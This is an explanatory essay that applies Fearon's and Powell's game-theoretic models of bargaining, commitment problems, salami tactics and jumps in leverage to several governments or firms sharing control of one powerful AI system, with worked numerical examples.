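# Bargaining over control of a shared AI when each concession changes future bargaining power

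## The bargaining problem when several principals share one AI

A powerful AI system may have to serve several parties at once. Two governments might pay for it together, a group of firms might pool their chips and staff, or rival factions inside one state might each hold part of the authority over it. A *principal* is a party whose goals the AI is there to serve and who has a say in controlling it. The principals have to agree on how much each one's goals count and on who holds which powers over the system, and they have to keep agreeing as their circumstances change. Political scientists built much of the relevant theory in the 1990s and 2000s for states that bargain over territory when either could go to war instead. Applying it to a shared AI is largely inference, and some parts carry over better than others.

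Part of the interest in shared control comes from the hope that it would prevent conflict. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of the ways AI could harm whole societies, suggest that technical means of sharing control over powerful AI systems could help prevent wars over how to use them, and they call for formal principles for doing so. They think any given attempt to resolve global conflicts with AI will probably fail, but that the possible gain is large enough to justify trying. They discuss at length the problem of sides that hold different beliefs. A mediator can often get both sides to agree by offering each one terms that look good on its own forecasts, much as a bet looks good to both bettors, but one side then does badly. If the mediator refuses to propose such terms, that side may leave the negotiation.

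Even if the two sides agree on every forecast, they can still fail to reach a deal, because each could take something by force or obstruction and the deal may change how much.

Suppose two governments, A and B, jointly fund one very capable AI. They have to agree on *objective weights*, the share between 0 and 1 that the AI gives to each government's goals. They also have to agree on *control rights*, which are powers over the AI itself, such as retraining it, changing its instructions, shutting it down or holding a copy. Let x be A's share of whatever they are dividing, so that B holds 1 − x. Using one number for both weights and control rights is a simplification, and it must be dropped when it matters that some rights strengthen their holder far more than others.

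A *breakdown* occurs when the agreement fails and one government seizes the data centre, sabotages the system, takes its half of the project home, or goes to war. A government's *leverage* is what it could secure for itself in a breakdown, and this determines what it can demand while the agreement still stands.

### The bargaining range

Suppose that A would control the whole AI after a breakdown with probability p = 0.6, and B with probability 0.4. Suppose also that each government would lose a tenth of the AI's total value through damage, delay and staff departures (c_A = c_B = 0.1). A can then expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a breakdown, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A prefers any agreement that gives it more than 0.5, and B prefers any that leaves it more than 0.3. Both governments therefore prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 over a breakdown.

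*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) derives this *bargaining range* in general form, from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width, c_A + c_B, is the total value a breakdown would destroy, and its position depends on p. If A's chance rose to 0.8, the range would move to 0.7–0.9, and a share of 0.6 that A had accepted earlier would no longer keep it in the agreement.

Fearon measures the costs relative to what is at stake, so the more A and B think the system is worth, the less the same physical damage counts. If each expects to lose only a hundredth of the total, the range shrinks to 0.59–0.61. The range is probably narrow for an AI that both governments regard as decisive for their future, but it still contains deals.

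Fearon's proof that the range exists assumes that there is one true probability that A prevails, whatever the two sides believe about it, and that the stakes are finely divisible. It also assumes that neither side is risk-seeking, so each likes a certain half share at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon thinks this last condition nearly always holds for states, with Hitler as a possible exception, and compares a leader who violates it to a compulsive gambler. The condition looks less safe for AI, because a government that expects the winner to take everything may see half of a decisive technology as barely better than none. If both governments valued a share at its square, so that half the AI was worth a quarter of the whole, A would hold out for at least 0.71 and B for at least 0.55, and no division could satisfy both.

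### Why a costly breakdown would ever happen

These assumptions create a puzzle, because A and B could agree beforehand on whatever outcome a breakdown would produce and keep the value it would destroy. Fearon complains that the usual explanations for war don't address this. The absence of a world government to stop A from using force doesn't explain why A would choose a costly option. A's expected gain from a breakdown doesn't explain it either, because A expects only 0.5 from a breakdown and could get 0.6 from an agreement.

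Fearon finds two explanations that work and a third that he doubts. One is private information combined with a motive to lie about it. Suppose A thinks its chance is 0.75, while B thinks its own chance is 0.55. A wants at least 0.65 and B wants at least 0.45, which adds up to more than the total available. Talking doesn't easily fix this, because each side gains by overstating its strength and knows that the other does too. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought victory over Japan almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even. In the account Fearon follows, Japan's government was willing to compromise but had no good way to correct the Russians. They had no reason to believe Japanese assurances about the army, and explaining the plan of attack might have spoiled it.

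Private information surely matters for AI too, since a government could hide a copy of the system or a secret way into it. From here on, however, A and B know p, both costs and each other's aims. No real pair of governments knows all this, but assuming it means that any breakdown that still occurs must have some cause other than bluffing or ignorance.

Fearon doubts the explanation from indivisible stakes, in which an issue allows only a few settlements and all of them may fall outside the bargaining range. His example is the dispute over the Spanish throne that set off the Franco-Prussian war, since only one prince could take the throne. But he points out that parties can nearly always create intermediate settlements by paying each other (as when the United States bought Louisiana from France), linking the issue to another one, taking turns, or drawing lots, as Mafia families have done over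 construction contracts. When they don't, he suspects the cause is more often domestic politics than the nature of the issue. The equivalent for A and B would be a single master key that can shut the AI down or rewrite it. They could hold it in alternate years, or toss a coin for it and compensate the loser, but the coin toss works only if the loser honours the result. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisible stakes should be seen as commitment problems, which is the explanation that matters most for a shared AI.

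A *commitment problem* arises when both sides prefer some deal to a breakdown, but the deal fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and nobody can make that side comply. States face this problem because no court above them can enforce their deals. Two firms in one country can usually go to court, so the problem should be milder for them, at least as long as a court could still compel whoever controls the AI.

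Fearon's simplest illustration is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers mutual peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. A and B face the same problem if seizing the AI by surprise improves the odds enough. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.75 when A moves first and 0.45 when B does. A will refrain only if it holds at least 0.65, and B will refrain only if A holds no more than 0.55. No division satisfies both, though many would be better for both than a breakdown if someone could enforce them. This happens whenever the gap between A's two chances exceeds c_A + c_B. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages between states have often been that large, and thinks they mostly shrink the range of acceptable divisions and make other problems worse. That is much less clear for an AI, because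 a few insiders might be able to lock the other side out in an hour.

Commitment problems also arise when leverage is about to shift, and the explanation uses two ideas from game theory. The first is *discounting*, which means that a party values a payoff less the longer it has to wait. A payoff of 1 next period is worth δ today, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. If δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 in every period forever, starting today, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 today. A patient party has a δ close to 1.

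*Subgame perfection* is a test that game theorists apply to predictions about strategic behaviour. A prediction passes if, at every point the game could reach, each party's plan is its best choice from there on. This rules out any threat or promise that a party would not want to carry out when the time came.

Now suppose A and B divide the AI's benefits again each period, with δ = 0.9. The stream of benefits is worth 10, and a breakdown does each side damage worth a tenth of that, or 1. A's chance of prevailing is 0.6 today, and both governments know it will be 0.8 from next period on, perhaps because A is finishing its own large data centre. In Fearon's version, A proposes every division, and B accepts it or breaks off.

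Starting next period, A will demand 0.9 each time, which is its new chance of 0.8 plus the 0.1 per period that B will give up to avoid the loss from a breakdown. A could promise today to ask for less, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger, so the promise is not credible under subgame perfection. The most A can credibly offer B is everything today, worth 1, followed by 0.1 a period, worth 0.9 today, for a total of 1.9. Breaking off now is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to B, so B breaks off. Both would have done better with a permanent division giving A 0.65 each period, which is worth 6.5 to A and 3.5 to B, compared with 5 and 3 from the breakdown.

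Fearon's general condition is that B breaks off whenever δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances now and later. Here the left side is 0.12 and the right side is 0.01, and B would break off if A's chance rose to anything above about 0.68. The result depends only a little on A making all the offers. If the two later settled in the middle of the new range, B would get 0.2 a period, and its total from waiting would be 2.8, still less than the 3 it gets by breaking off now.

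B in this example fears the peace it will have to accept later, not a later attack by A. Fearon reads German thinking in 1914 partly this way. German leaders expected a stronger Russia to push harder in the Balkans at Austria's expense, and a Russian promise of restraint would have been "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He claims only that this probably made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself. He also notes that the rising side may do better by handing over or limiting some of its new strength than by provoking a breakdown while it is still weak. A, for instance, might give B a share of the new data centre.

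### When the concession itself moves the leverage

In that example, A's leverage grows for reasons outside the bargain. With a shared AI, the thing A and B are dividing may itself be a source of leverage. If they are splitting computing time for medical research, a larger share for A means better medicine for its citizens and leaves p roughly unchanged. If A instead gets the sole right to retrain the AI, p may rise. Territory also varies in this way. Ordinary farmland mostly benefits a government without adding much to its leverage, while the Golan Heights, the plateau between Israel and Syria, also gives the government that holds it a military position it can use in every later negotiation.

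When A asks for a little more, B therefore has to consider how the concession would change A's bargaining power. Suppose the two have settled on x = 0.6 and A now asks for 0.65. On the original odds, that is well inside the range, and B would be foolish to fight over it. But if the extra 0.05 consists of a control right that raises p to 0.8, the range moves to 0.7–0.9, and 0.65 will not satisfy A for long. By conceding a twentieth of the total value, B would end up losing at least a quarter of its 0.4 share.

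The idea that a concession can change later bargaining power goes back to R. Harrison Wagner's *Peace, War, and the Balance of Power* (1994). Wagner wanted to explain why scholars had defended every possible relation between the distribution of power and the likelihood of war. He argued that one of the most important factors is whether the terms of a compromise change the distribution of power between the parties, and with it the chance that the agreement holds. Fearon briefly applied the point to strategic territory a year later. One state may prefer war to the status quo, and the other may prefer war to even a limited concession, because the first cannot commit itself not to exploit what it gains. The territory then looks indivisible to an outsider, but the obstacle is the first state's inability to commit. Fearon's example is the Winter War of 1939. Finland refused to cede some tiny islands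 that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns feared he would use them to press for more. Fearon says only that this "may have led or contributed to" a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

The full treatment is a conference draft, *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996). Fearon credits Wagner as the first, to his knowledge, to have thought about the problem in this way. He suggests that it could arise among firms and political parties as well as states. Firms might face it when they bargain over market shares, if a bigger share helps a firm win a price war, and parties might face it when they negotiate an electoral system that will determine their strength in the legislature. Principals that share an AI seem to fit the list, though this is an inference from his examples.

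He also explains that the problem needs a model because intuition supports opposite answers. Bargaining might break down because the side that gains can't promise to stop, or it might end in peaceful deadlock because each side, seeing where concessions lead, would refuse to make any. Neither is the usual result in Fearon's 1996 model. If each concession can be small and shifts the odds only a little, the parties keep making concessions and no breakdown occurs. Powell later traced preventive war, first-strike attacks and bargaining over sources of power to one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power.

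## Why small concessions are accepted: Fearon's model step by step

Fearon's 1996 draft models bargaining over territory, which is the easiest case to start with. As before, both sides know the odds and the costs. They also discount the future equally.

### The game

Two states, A and B, share a strip of land. A holds a fraction x of it and B holds the rest. At the start of each period t, A proposes a new division x_t. If B accepts, each side benefits from its share for that period and the game continues. If B fights, the war ends the game. The winner keeps all the land forever, and each side bears a one-time cost, c_A or c_B. A wins with probability p(x_{t−1}), which depends on A's share of the land in the previous period.

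Fearon uses last period's share because he pictures A's demand as a sudden land grab. If B fights back immediately, A has had no time to draw troops or taxes from what it took, so the old odds apply. If B waits, A starts the next period with better odds. One period therefore lasts about as long as A needs to turn a gain into military strength.

Let x again be A's share of influence over the shared AI, and let each side's payoff in a period be what the AI does for that side. A might demand revised instructions or a new rule about who may retrain the system. This interpretation is not Fearon's.

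The assumption that only A makes offers fits a project that A hosts. Fearon thinks it suits a dictator who bargains with an opposition group over state revenue or civil liberties, because the dictator already runs the state. A government that owns the data centre and employs the engineers is in much the same position.

The model's assumption about timing is less secure. If A gains more training time, or more staff who know the system, its leverage grows over months and B can react while the old odds still hold. If A gains a complete copy of the system, its leverage may rise the same day. In that case B cannot respond before the odds change, which is closer to the surprise seizure in the gunslinger example.

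The all-or-nothing ending may also seem wrong for an AI project, since a failed partnership could leave each government with half of the equipment. Fearon mentions another interpretation, in which p(x) is the share A holds after the fight and bargaining resumes from there. He reports very similar results for that version, based on work he had not yet finished.

### What B will accept

As in the previous section, δ = 0.9, the stream of benefits is worth 10 and c_B = 1. A and B start with equal shares, so x = 0.5. We assume for now that p(x) = x, so A's chance of prevailing always equals its share.

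If B breaks off now, it expects 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. Suppose A demands 0.51 and B accepts. B gets 0.49 this period. Next period it can still break off, at slightly worse odds, and expect 0.49 × 10 − 1 = 3.9, which is worth 3.51 today. The total is 4.00, so B is indifferent between accepting and breaking off. If A demanded 0.52, accepting would give B 0.48 + 3.42 = 3.90, so B would break off.

This calculation values B's position next period at only what B could get by breaking off then, because A will make the next offer too and will again leave B barely willing to accept. Both sides can work this out in advance.

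For any p, B is indifferent when

(1 − p(x_{t−1}))/(1 − δ) − c_B = (1 − x_t) + δ[(1 − p(x_t))/(1 − δ) − c_B]

The left side is the value of breaking off today. The right side is one period of peace plus the value of being able to break off tomorrow, at tomorrow's odds. Multiplying through by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

(1 − δ)x_t + δp(x_t) = p(x_{t−1}) + c_B(1 − δ)²

With the numbers above, this is 0.1x_t + 0.9p(x_t) = p(x_{t−1}) + 0.01. B gives a weight of only 0.1 to the share that A takes and 0.9 to that share's effect on the odds.

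The last term, 0.01, is how much A can extract because B wants to avoid a breakdown. It is small because a concession of this kind only postpones the threat of breakdown by one period. Delaying a breakdown loss of 1 by one period is worth only 0.1 to B today. Giving up 0.01 in every period from now on also has a present value of 0.1, so B will concede 0.01 for the delay.

If influence over the AI did not affect leverage, so that p stayed at 0.5, A could demand 0.60 at once. B would accept, because 0.4 in every period is worth 4, the same as breaking off. But A could then get nothing more. Fearon therefore finds some truth in the idea that B resists more when concessions would weaken its future position. B refuses demands that it would accept if they did not affect that position, and A's first gain is a tenth of what it would otherwise be.

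### Why neither side breaks off

Fearon proves that if p is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in x never makes p jump, this game has only one subgame perfect outcome, and no war occurs in it. As with the bargaining range, the stakes must also be finely divisible and neither side can be risk-seeking.

A can always find a demand that B will just accept, because B's payoff from accepting falls continuously as A's demand rises from 0 to 1. If A demanded nothing and left B the whole AI, B would prefer that to a breakdown. If A demanded everything, B would prefer the breakdown, unless B was already so weak that a breakdown was worth nothing to it. So at some demand, B's payoff from accepting must equal its payoff from breaking off. That demand may be smaller than A's present share, in which case A has to give up some of that share.

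A also has to prefer this demand to a breakdown, and it does. In the example, the whole stream is worth 10 and B gets 4 in either case, so A gets 6 from the peaceful path. If A's cost of breakdown is also 1, a breakdown gives it only 4. As Powell explains in his restatement of the model, B is indifferent, so it has no positive reason to fight, and A has none because it gets everything that peace saves.

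The argument does not require the odds to change slowly. Suppose that around the midpoint p rises twenty times as fast as x. The formula then gives a first slice of about 0.0006 of the total, which raises A's chance by about 0.011. When p(x) = x, the first slice is 0.01 and A's chance rises by 0.01. In both cases B gives up roughly one percentage point of leverage per period, and A has to keep its demands small enough to stay within that limit. Some powers over an AI may not be divisible into slices that small, and then the guarantee against breakdown fails.

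### Salami tactics

Once B has conceded 0.51, A can repeat the exercise. When p(x) = x, it gains another 0.01 every period. After ten periods A holds 0.60, which it could have had at once if influence did not affect leverage, and it keeps going. After forty periods it holds 0.90. A breakdown is then worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to B, so B has no threat left and A can take the remaining tenth in a single step. (Fearon's draft continues with steps of 0.01 until A holds everything after fifty periods. That would give B a negative payoff near the end, which B could avoid by never resisting.)

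B foresees all of this from the start and still accepts each demand, because the whole path is worth 4 to it, the same as a permanent share of 0.4. B holds more than 0.4 for the first nine periods and less after the tenth, and a payoff forty periods away is worth less than 2% of the same payoff today. If a period is a year, B's present government gets decent terms for itself by giving away its successors' influence.

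More patience on both sides slows the process without stopping it. With δ = 0.99, and a breakdown that still costs B a tenth of the whole stream, the slice falls to 0.001 and A needs about 400 periods to reach 0.90. (When only one side is patient, other considerations enter.)

This pattern is usually called *salami tactics*. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article on expansion by states that want to avoid a major war, traces the phrase at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted of slicing up his domestic rivals by getting them to abandon parts of their own party. Thomas Schelling later applied the idea to the Cold War. Rákosi and his rivals competed within one country's politics, so the original case is arguably closer to a jointly run AI than later border disputes are.

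The article defines salami tactics as repeated, limited *faits accomplis*, in which a state changes the situation first and leaves its adversary to decide whether to start a larger conflict to reverse the change. The political scientist Dan Altman found that since the First World War states have been roughly nine times more likely to gain territory this way than by coercive threat. His finding gives empirical support to Fearon's choice to let A act and B respond.

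*Salami Tactics* argues that the method is most attractive when retaliation would be damaging, the change is hard to reverse, the move is easy to make, the adversary does not much fear further moves, and the aggressor expects more opportunities later. A government that hosts a shared AI could meet most of these conditions. Changing the system's instructions takes almost no effort, and B may be unable to undo retraining unless it has kept an earlier copy.

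The condition about fear is a difference from Fearon's model. In the article, the adversary doesn't know how far the aggressor means to go, so the aggressor gains by looking modest or by blaming a move on someone who acted without permission. In Fearon's model, B knows that A will take everything and concedes anyway. If his game describes a shared AI at all well, B will need more than knowledge of A's plan to stop the erosion. It will also need better odds in a breakdown or a less damaging way to respond. B's only response in his game is total breakdown, and the size of A's slices depends directly on how much that would hurt B. The article's model allows economic sanctions and other limited punishments, which may let an adversary resist smaller moves.

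A similar argument appears in the debate over whether states should deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, reports the objection that such a threat lacks a clear trigger. The United States could enlarge its computing capacity and training runs gradually, so that there is "never a clear discontinuity" at which China must act. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence often works without precise lines. American generals have said that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear force, and no rival seems eager to test where that threat begins.

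In Fearon's game, B has trouble defending even a clear line. Suppose B announces it will break off if A ever goes beyond 0.60. When A holds 0.60 and takes a further slice of slightly less than 0.01, breaking off is worth 3 to B and accepting is worth slightly more than 3, so B accepts, as A knew it would. B can credibly defend only a line one slice beyond what A already holds. Vagueness could still help B if A were unsure of B's costs, because A would then risk a breakdown by taking too much at once, but Fearon's game leaves out that uncertainty.

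### Defence dominance and offence dominance

So far A's odds have matched its share one for one. Fearon shows that the long-run result depends on how quickly the odds change around an even split. International relations scholars call it *defence dominance* when taking territory is hard and *offence dominance* when it is easy, though they disagree on exact definitions. Fearon uses the terms to describe the slope of p, so a little more territory barely improves a state's odds under defence dominance but improves them a lot under offence dominance.

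Fearon's simplest version is a straight line, p(x) = ½(1 − b) + bx, capped at 0 and 1. Equal shares give equal odds for any value of b. When b = 0.5, defence is dominant, and a principal with almost no share still has about a one-in-four chance of winning if bargaining breaks down. When b = 2, offence is dominant, and a principal with three-quarters of the total is certain to win.

With b = 0.5, the indifference condition becomes x_t = 0.064 + 0.909x_{t−1}. A's share closes one-eleventh of its remaining distance to 0.70 each period, so it converges to 0.70. With b = 2, the condition becomes x_t = 1.053x_{t−1} − 0.021. A share of exactly 0.40 would now stay constant, but if A's share starts anywhere else, its distance from 0.40 grows by one-nineteenth each period.

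*Bargaining and War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2013), a survey of formal models, works through a version of Fearon's game and gives a quick check for these values. A division can stay where it is only if x − p(x) = (1 − δ)c_B, which is 0.1 here. Both values pass: A's chance, p(x), is 0.60 at x = 0.70 with b = 0.5, and 0.30 at x = 0.40 with b = 2.

The table gives A's share over time when the two sides start equal, with δ = 0.9 and c_B = 1.

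| How A's odds respond to its share | After 1 period | After 10 | After 20 | After 40 | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (p stays at 0.5) | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.60 |
| Slowly (b = 0.5) | 0.518 | 0.623 | 0.670 | 0.696 | 0.70 |
| One for one (b = 1) | 0.510 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.900 | 1, in period 41 |
| Quickly (b = 2) | 0.505 | 0.567 | 0.679 | 1 | 1, in period 23 |

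(For b = 2, Fearon's formula without the correction for B's last periods would give 26.)

All four paths are worth 4 to B at the outset, so a B that looks only at present value has no reason to prefer one to another, even though they leave it in very different positions. Early on, A's share of influence is a misleading guide to how B will fare. After ten periods that share has changed least in the offence-dominant case, because B resists hardest when each concession loses it the most leverage, yet this is the case in which B is left with nothing soonest.

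A's starting share matters a great deal under offence dominance and very little under defence dominance. Under defence dominance (b = 0.5), suppose A begins with 0.90. B's tenth is worth 1 if B keeps it for ever, but its 0.3 chance of winning in a breakdown is worth 2. A therefore has to hand some influence back, and its share falls towards 0.70. Under offence dominance (b = 2), A ends up with everything if it starts at 0.41, but its share falls if it starts at 0.39. If A begins at 0.35, it has to appease B for 23 periods, even though it makes all the offers, and ends with 0.10. A keeps that tenth because B could take it only through a breakdown, and the last tenth isn't worth that to B.

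Fearon suggests that the two cases differ because, under defence dominance, the side that concedes loses its share faster than its odds of winning a war, so it becomes less willing to concede more. Under offence dominance, each concession leaves it in the same position with less strength to resist. Baliga and Sjöström mention another effect, which they credit to the economists Beviá and Corchón. A state that has received a transfer has more to lose in a war and less to win, which can make it less aggressive if the transfer doesn't improve its odds too much.

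Some views of AI progress imply offence dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, saying that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can help to build better ones. He was talking about competitors, but the same could hold inside a shared project if A can use its extra influence to improve its own tools or train its own staff, so that a small majority grows. By contrast, Fearon notes that many scholars regard nuclear weapons as making defence dominant among the major powers, and Delaney lists, without necessarily endorsing, the argument that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. If this is right, two nuclear-armed governments might keep substantial leverage however little influence they had over the AI, but two firms, or two factions inside one government, have no such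 protection.

### Losing without a fight

Fearon calls the outcome efficient because no war destroys any of the value. With b = 1 or b = 2, A and B never break off, but their original agreement is gone within a few decades and B ends up with no say over the AI. Near the end, B prefers to "go out of business" quietly, as Fearon puts it, because it would almost surely lose a fight.

An unbroken record of cooperation is therefore weak evidence that a bargain over a shared AI is safe. The parties to a treaty or joint venture could meet every quarter and both vote for each adjustment while one of them gradually loses its influence over the AI.

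Real states sometimes fight when they could expect to lose, as Fearon notes of Finland and Poland in 1939 and Chechnya in 1994. He suggests that they may have cared about their reputation or hoped for rescue, and that leaders sometimes face different incentives from their citizens. Any of these could lead a weakened principal to sabotage the AI when the calculation above implies that it would give up. The prediction of a peaceful end is probably the least reliable part of the model, though a firm that could sell its remaining stake has fewer reasons than a nation to fight a losing battle.

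### How much depends on who makes the offers

A's power to make every offer helps it. To find out how much of the result depends on this, Fearon considers every bargaining procedure in which both sides can fight in any period instead of accepting a deal. The parties might take turns making offers, name their demands simultaneously, or use a different procedure each period. He looks only at peaceful paths along which the share moves in one direction.

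The result depends on when a principal is *dissatisfied*, meaning that it would prefer a breakdown now to keeping the present division forever. If both costs are 1 and δ is 0.9, A is dissatisfied when p(x) is more than 0.1 above x, and B is dissatisfied when p(x) is more than 0.1 below x. A and B can't both be dissatisfied at the same division. Fearon shows that no peaceful path can move against a dissatisfied side, because that side would do better to force a breakdown immediately than to let its position get worse.

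With b = 0.5, A is dissatisfied below 0.30 and B is dissatisfied above 0.70. Unless the starting point is extreme, every path ends between those values, and the procedure only determines where. A reaches 0.70 when it makes all the offers, and by symmetry B could hold A to 0.30 if B made them all.

With b = 2, A is dissatisfied between 0.60 and 0.90, and B is dissatisfied between 0.10 and 0.40. If A starts in its zone of dissatisfaction, every peaceful path takes it to at least 0.90. If it starts in B's zone, every path takes it to 0.10 or less. No procedure saves the weaker side from there, so long as the bargaining stays peaceful. Between 0.40 and 0.60 both sides could live with the division for ever, and the procedure decides whether they do. This middle zone narrows as both sides become more patient or as breakdowns become cheaper, until only an exactly equal split can last. (Fearon proves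 his theorem for smooth curves. These boundaries come from applying the same definitions to the straight-line examples.)

When p(x) = x, neither side is ever dissatisfied, and the outcome depends entirely on the bargaining procedure. B loses everything over 41 periods only because A has the right to make the offers. Fearon shows that if both sides instead made their demands simultaneously, and incompatible demands led to war, almost any slow enough path could be an equilibrium, including a stable peace, the elimination of either side, or a war.

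### Giving both sides a veto

In a footnote, Fearon considers procedures in which both sides must agree before the division changes. He conjectures that any division would then last as long as neither side is dissatisfied with it. He offers no proof and limits the claim to efficient outcomes.

In the example, when A demands 0.51, B has to accept or break off unless it has a veto. A veto lets B refuse and keep the division at 0.50. A could respond by threatening a breakdown, but a breakdown would give A 4, while keeping half the influence for ever gives it 5, so B can safely ignore the threat.

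If the conjecture is right, a veto would make every division stable when p(x) = x. With b = 0.5, it would protect any division between 0.30 and 0.70, and a more lopsided division would move only to the nearer edge of that range. With b = 2, it would protect divisions between 0.40 and 0.60. If A already held 0.65, it would prefer a breakdown to the current division, and B would have to keep conceding despite its veto. Under offence dominance, the principals would therefore need to have the veto in place while they are still roughly equal.

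For a shared AI, a veto might mean that nobody can change the system's instructions or retrain it without approval from both governments. A treaty alone would not be enough if the system still let A's engineers make changes without B's approval. A could then act first and leave B to choose between accepting the change and breaking off, as in the game without a veto.

A veto also fixes the division but doesn't stop each side's odds in a breakdown from changing. Fearon cites an earlier model by Powell in which both states must agree to any change, and war is most likely when the existing division no longer matches their relative power. Suppose a veto protects an equal split of influence over the AI, but A finishes the data centre from the earlier example and its chance of winning in a breakdown rises to 0.8. A breakdown is now worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 to A, against 5 from the agreement, so B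 can veto a new split only by accepting a breakdown.

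## When one concession is too large: jumps in leverage and Powell's condition

Fearon's peaceful result requires A to make each demand small enough for B to accept, but some powers over an AI can't be divided into steps that small. For example, a government either can retrain the system without the other's approval or it can't.

Suppose A and B share influence equally, but A would prevail in a breakdown with probability 0.65. As before, δ = 0.9, the whole stream of benefits is worth 10 and a breakdown costs each side 1. A is dissatisfied because keeping half the benefits forever is worth 5 to A, while a breakdown is worth 5.5. A breakdown is worth 2.5 to B. Both would prefer a permanent share of 0.6 for A to a breakdown, since it is worth 6 to A and 4 to B.

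Now suppose the only way to raise A's share to 0.6 is to give it the sole right to retrain the AI, and that this right lifts A's chance of prevailing to 0.8. If B agrees, it gets 0.4 this period. After that, the stronger A will keep demanding more until B is barely willing to stay. B's future is then worth only 1, its payoff from a breakdown at that point. B's total from agreeing is 0.4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3, less than the 2.5 it gets by breaking off now, so B breaks off.

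As Fearon explains, the bargain fails because A can't bind itself to stop at 0.6.

### How small a jump is enough

A *jump in leverage* is a point at which a small concession raises the other side's chance of prevailing by a large amount. Let p be A's chance now and p⁺ its chance just after the concession. Fearon's indifference formula turns into a condition for breakdown. B prefers to break off when

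δp⁺ − p > c_B(1 − δ)² − (1 − δ)x

The left side is roughly the leverage B loses. On the right, the first term is what B gains by delaying the cost of a breakdown for one period, and the second reflects how little B gets in that period if A already holds a large share.

With x = 0.5, p = 0.65 and the other numbers as above, B breaks off if A's chance rises past about 0.678, a jump of 0.028. If δ = 0.99 and a breakdown still costs each side a tenth of the whole stake, a jump of about 0.0025 is enough. (These figures apply Fearon's formula to the example and are not his.) Patience hurts here because B enjoys its remaining share for only one period before the next demand but has less leverage from then on. In most repeated dealings patience helps, because the parties have more to lose from a quarrel.

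The condition leads to a breakdown only if A is dissatisfied. If A's chance before the concession were 0.55, a breakdown would be worth 4.5 to A, less than the 5 from the equal split. B would still refuse to hand over the retraining right, but A would accept the refusal and the division would not change. The same jump can therefore keep a division in place for years and then cause a breakdown when A's outside position improves.

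Fearon gives an extreme example in which a river runs halfway between two capitals. A state can defend itself while it controls its own bank, but it faces rapid conquest if it loses that bank. Both states can accept the river as their border while they are about equally strong. If one becomes better at turning its resources into military power, it may prefer war to the old border. The other can't satisfy it by giving up a strip of land on its own bank, because losing that strip would expose it to rapid conquest. With the costs used here, the stronger state becomes dissatisfied when its chance of winning a war from the river border exceeds 0.6.

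A voting rule could have the same effect as the river. If A and B each held five of ten cryptographic keys and any six could authorise a change to the AI, the sixth key would be worth far more than the other nine. This comparison is an inference, but Fearon's other examples of jumps, such as border fortifications and land shaped so that it favours whoever holds it, also involve a small addition that completes something.

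He also reports Wagner's suggestion that jumps may come from how people think. Leaders may believe they have a chance with what they hold now but would surely be crushed if they gave up any more, rather than seeing their odds change gradually with each concession. If so, a government might break off negotiations over a control right that engineers considered minor, because its leaders had come to see that right as their last protection.

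### When influence comes in lumps

Indivisible steps create a similar problem even if p is smooth. Fearon considers a version of the game in which only a limited set of divisions is possible. For example, a government could value a stretch of territory only if it controls all of it, or the parties could be choosing among a handful of electoral systems. Rules for governing an AI might resemble the electoral systems, since principals can choose among unanimity, a two-thirds vote and a simple majority, with few options in between.

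Suppose influence over the AI comes in tenths, and A's chance of prevailing is 0.50 at an equal split, 0.77 when it holds six tenths and 0.93 when it holds seven. These values follow a type of offence-dominant curve that Fearon uses, with the steepness chosen for illustration. If the split is equal and A demands six tenths, B can break off and get 4. Accepting would give B 0.4 now and leave it with a breakdown worth about 1.3 next period, for a total of about 1.6. B refuses, and A drops the demand because an equal split is worth 5 to it and a breakdown only 4, so the split stays equal.

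If A starts with six tenths instead, the bargain breaks down. A would get about 6.7 from a breakdown but only 6 from keeping its share, so it is dissatisfied. B would get about 1.3 from a breakdown, but if it gave up another tenth, it would get 0.3 now and then nothing, because A would be strong enough to take the rest unopposed. Neither side will accept what the other can offer, even though both would do better if A's share were fixed at 0.7 for ever.

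Fearon finds that, in general, rough balance is stable, moderate imbalance leads to war, and extreme imbalance is stable again because the stronger side has too little left to gain from a war. If A held nine tenths here, it would not start a breakdown over the last tenth, which is worth 1 to it. But A wouldn't need a breakdown to get that tenth, since B could only lose by resisting. The division stops changing at the extremes only if B's threat is still worth carrying out, which requires the loss from a breakdown to be small relative to what B has left.

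Making each concession smaller helps only up to a point. Fearon finds that sufficiently patient parties will refuse even the smallest possible concession, however small it is, because a small permanent loss of leverage outweighs one more period of peace. Under offence dominance, the larger side makes the demands that lead to war. Under defence dominance, the smaller side does, because its odds of winning exceed its share.

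This analysis probably overstates the danger somewhat. Fearon assumes that after a concession, B can expect no more than it would get from a breakdown at the new odds. That holds when A can always find another demand that B will only just accept. When influence comes in lumps, A may get stuck at the new division, because the next lump is too much for B to give up and A isn't dissatisfied enough to fight for it. B would then keep its remaining share for good, so it might accept a step that it would refuse by Fearon's calculation.

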